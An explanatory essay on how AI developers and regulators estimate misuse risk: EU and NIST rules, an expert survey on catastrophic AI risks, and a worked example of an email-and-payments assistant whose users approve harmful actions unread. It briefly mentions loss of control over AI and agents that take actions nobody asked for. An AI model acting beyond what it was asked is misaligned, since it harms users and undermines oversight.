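The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which began to apply in August 2025. Under the Act's original timetable, the European Commission could start fining providers a year later. Developers of the most capable models have to assess and reduce large-scale risks, but Gardhouse and colleagues find that the Act contains little about malicious misuse. The code of practice for these models, which companies can sign to help show that they comply, has much more extensive requirements. Its safety and security chapter lists four risks that signatories must always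 consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control over the AI. Signatories have to model how each harm could come about, test for it, estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable, and keep monitoring after release. To do this, companies have to make predictions about attackers, which the code requires them to document.

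The closest equivalent in the United States is *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), voluntary draft guidance from the U.S. AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). It covers marginal risk and sets seven objectives for developers: identify possible misuse, plan for it, protect the model from unauthorised access, measure the risk, reduce it before release, monitor and respond afterwards, and publish how they manage it. The institute acknowledges that people may use a general-purpose model in fields its developer never considered. It also warns that testers may lack an attacker's time, money or expertise, and that imitating an attacker realistically can be dangerous or unethical.

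The draft came out on 15 January 2025. Five days later, President Trump revoked the executive order it was partly based on. There seems to be no final version. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, an entry in a database of regulation, records that the consultation closed that March and lists no later step.

NIST has since paid more attention to agents that do things nobody asked for. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices for such incidents. "Super intelligence" is the agencies' term for advanced AI, and the guidance is mainly for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. A report announced in NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) also covers misuse, and lists the division of responsibility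 between developers, deployers and users as future work. That division matters a great deal when an agent proposes a harmful action and the user approves it.

None of these rules solves the problem of foreseeing how people will use a system that has no single purpose. But developers can often still foresee users' habits. People will connect more accounts than a task needs, approve requests without reading them and keep using a feature after the product's description says not to. These habits recur whether someone is planning a wedding or running a warehouse, so a developer can measure them in one setting and make a cautious guess about another.

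### What 272 experts expected

When assessors have no measurements, they often ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) questioned 272 AI specialists between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and can then change their own answers. The study had three rounds, and 214 of the specialists completed all of them.

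For each of 24 risks, the experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm it might cause over the next five years, from negligible to catastrophic. Catastrophic meant, for example, more than a million deaths or a financial loss of at least $100 billion. On average, they gave AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks a 21% chance of catastrophe if companies and governments carried on as they were, and 12% if they took practical, affordable precautions. This form of misuse tied with dangerous capabilities and competition between developers for the highest average severity, 3.49 out of 5. When the experts picked the three risks that worried them most, 27% included it, more than for any other risk.

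Overreliance and unsafe use ranked 20th by severity but eighth among the experts' top concerns. Loss of human agency and autonomy, which includes handing key decisions to AI, was not in the top five on either list. The experts still gave every risk at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, even with precautions.

The gap for overreliance may be partly due to who answered each question. Experts rated severity only for risks they said they knew about, whereas everyone chose top concerns from the full list. Saeri and colleagues also suggest that the severity scale may have missed something the experts cared about. One expert described overreliance as a gradual loss of judgement that is very hard to reverse once institutions depend on AI. The scale covered ten areas of harm, including physical harm, civil rights and privacy, but none directly describes a loss of judgement.

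The meaning of "catastrophic" was also unclear. One expert wrote that AI financial scams already exceeded "the catastrophic threshold of $20b per year". The scale had no yearly threshold, but $20 billion a year adds up to $100 billion over five years. This expert was apparently adding up many small losses, while others may have pictured a single disaster. A government would prepare very differently for the two, and it can't learn which to expect from an average of such answers.

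Readers can also easily misuse the percentages by combining them into an overall chance of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues warn against this, because the experts never estimated that chance and the same events could count under several headings. For example, experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe under existing practices, which would make the chance of at least one catastrophe in five years at least 85% if those risks were independent.

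Specialists in a risk tend to give extreme outcomes higher probabilities than people with good forecasting records do, and those who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Subject experts don't always predict people's performance well either. Virologists, for example, greatly overestimated how many beginners would succeed in the laboratory trial. Saeri and colleagues describe their percentages as a summary of beliefs, not as calibrated frequencies. Such beliefs are a reasonable guide to what researchers should measure next, and the reasons experts give can reveal an untested route to harm. But a developer shouldn't use the 21% in a calculation as if it were an observed frequency.

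Experts in the study thought users and members of the public were the most vulnerable to the risks, but they gave governments and the developers of general-purpose AI the main responsibility for dealing with most risks. On that view, a developer that knows its users rarely check can't meet its responsibility by advising them to check more.

### An assistant that sends email and makes payments

Suppose a company has built an assistant that can send email and make payments. All the figures here are invented. Two million people will each use it for 20 actions a week, or 40 million actions in total. One action in a million would do serious harm, such as paying a month's rent to a stranger or sending a medical file to the wrong person. That makes 40 harmful actions a week if nobody checks them first.

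If $a$ is the share of actions that run without review and $c$ is the share of harmful actions that users catch when they do review, the number that get through is

$$40 \times \big(1 - c\,(1-a)\big)$$

The company first expects users to review every action and catch 90% of the harmful ones, so four a week get through. After looking at how people use similar agents, it expects 40% of actions to run unreviewed and users to catch only 15% of the harmful actions they do review. With the same assistant, about 36 harmful actions a week now get through, nine times as many.

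Requiring approval for every action would help little. If users still catch only 15% of the harmful actions they see, the number that get through falls from 36 to 34. It may not fall even that far, because people who get more requests may read each one less carefully. The company would do better to ask less often. Suppose 2% of actions, such as payments to new recipients, account for 80% of the harm. If the assistant asks only about those, the average user gets one request every two and a half weeks instead of 12 a week, and might read it. If users then catch 70% of the harmful actions they see, about 18 get through. If the company also holds risky messages and payments for an hour while a separate program checks them, and this stops half of the remaining harmful actions, the total falls to about nine.

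| What users and the company do | Harmful actions that get through each week |
|---|---|
| Users review everything and catch 90% | 4 |
| 40% of actions run unreviewed, and users catch 15% of the rest | about 36 |
| Company requires review of everything, and users catch 15% | 34 |
| Company asks only about the riskiest 2%, and users catch 70% | about 18 |
| The same, with an hour's delay and an automatic check | about 9 |

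Whether nine is acceptable depends on the benefits and on what would happen without the assistant. People also send files to the wrong address and fall for false invoices when they do these jobs themselves. If they would make 20 equally serious mistakes a week by hand, the assistant prevents 16 under the company's first prediction and adds 16 under its second. Whether the product improves safety therefore depends on how carefully people read. This comparison is too simple, because people would probably send fewer emails without the assistant.

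Suppose the company decides to accept at most ten harmful actions a week. Under its first prediction, it could release the assistant to everyone. Under its second, it would have to stop at about 550,000 users or make the assistant more than three times as reliable. With the new approval system and the delay, it could again release to everyone, but only if users catch at least 62.5% of the harmful requests. The expected rate is about 70%, so the company should start with fewer people, say 500,000, and measure the actual rate before expanding.

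The company can tell from ordinary logs how many requests users approve, but not how many harmful ones they miss. To find out, it could tell users that it runs occasional tests, then plant harmless false requests and cancel any that people approve. With a thousand of these, it could measure a catch rate of 70% to within about three percentage points. Knowing about the tests might make people more careful, so the company should also count complaints and reversed payments. And it should decide in advance what it will do if the catch rate is too low, such as switching off payments to new recipients, because it will be under more pressure to keep the feature once people depend on it.

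Approval doesn't protect against misuse, because fraudsters will approve their own fraudulent emails. Suppose one user in 100,000 is a fraudster, or 20 people in total, and each sends 2,000 emails a week. If one email in 1,000 succeeds, they defraud 40 people a week, which is more than the number of accidents in any row of the table. Their emails would be hard to notice in average figures because they make up only 0.1% of all actions. A limit of 200 emails a week to new recipients would cut the number of victims to four, if the fraudsters didn't open more accounts, and would inconvenience almost no one else. Some of the 40 victims would have lost money anyway, because fraudsters already have ways to send email in bulk, so the marginal risk may be much smaller than 40 victims a week.

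### If users are too unpredictable

Some people object that user behaviour is too unpredictable to base a safety decision on. The 15% and the 70% in the example could both be badly wrong, and a new feature or a popular video could change people's habits within a week. They think a developer should instead look at what the system can do and plan for the worst.

In *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, a response to the first NIST draft, Schuett, Williams and other GovAI researchers make a more moderate proposal. They argue that developers should not decide whether to release a model by comparing its estimated risk with a fixed limit. They suggest that thresholds could also be based on a model's capabilities, with adequate safeguards in place once it reaches them. They also want developers of the most capable models to prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence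 that a system is safe enough in a particular setting.

This has a practical advantage, because a company can test whether its model gives useful help with a cyberattack but can't count the people who will want that help. The approach still depends on predictions about users, since people set thresholds only for abilities they think someone would misuse. A safety case for the email assistant would also need a claim about whether its users read what they approve.

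Assuming the worst is a prediction too, and sometimes a good one. If the company assumes that nobody checks anything, it plans for 40 harmful actions a week instead of 36. The pessimistic assumption has almost no downside here, and it keeps the company from relying on a safeguard that barely works. For fraud, the worst case would be that all two million users are fraudsters, and nobody could release the assistant, or even ordinary email, on that assumption. The company therefore has to estimate how many users are dishonest.

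Pessimism about users can also cause harm. If the company removes the payment feature, some customers will do without it, but others may give their bank passwords to an agent with weaker safeguards, as many users of OpenClaw gave it access to their accounts. To judge whether removing the feature makes people safer, the company has to predict how many will do each.

The objection also overlooks that groups can be easier to predict than individuals. An insurer can estimate how many drivers will crash next year without knowing which ones. Likewise, the share of users who approve requests without reading them may be fairly stable even if nobody can predict what one user will do. This doesn't work for harms that a single person could cause, because an estimate can be accurate for the other two million users and still miss that person.

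A developer can deal with much of the uncertainty by varying its predictions and checking whether its decision changes. If the assistant is acceptable whether users catch 65% of harmful requests or 95%, the developer doesn't need the exact figure. If the decision depends on that figure, the developer can measure it with a small release, as long as people can recover from the early mistakes. It can't learn this way about a model that might help someone start an epidemic, because the first failure could be the disaster it was trying to avoid. In that case, it has good reason to plan for the most dangerous user it can reasonably imagine, even if it expects such people to be extremely rare.
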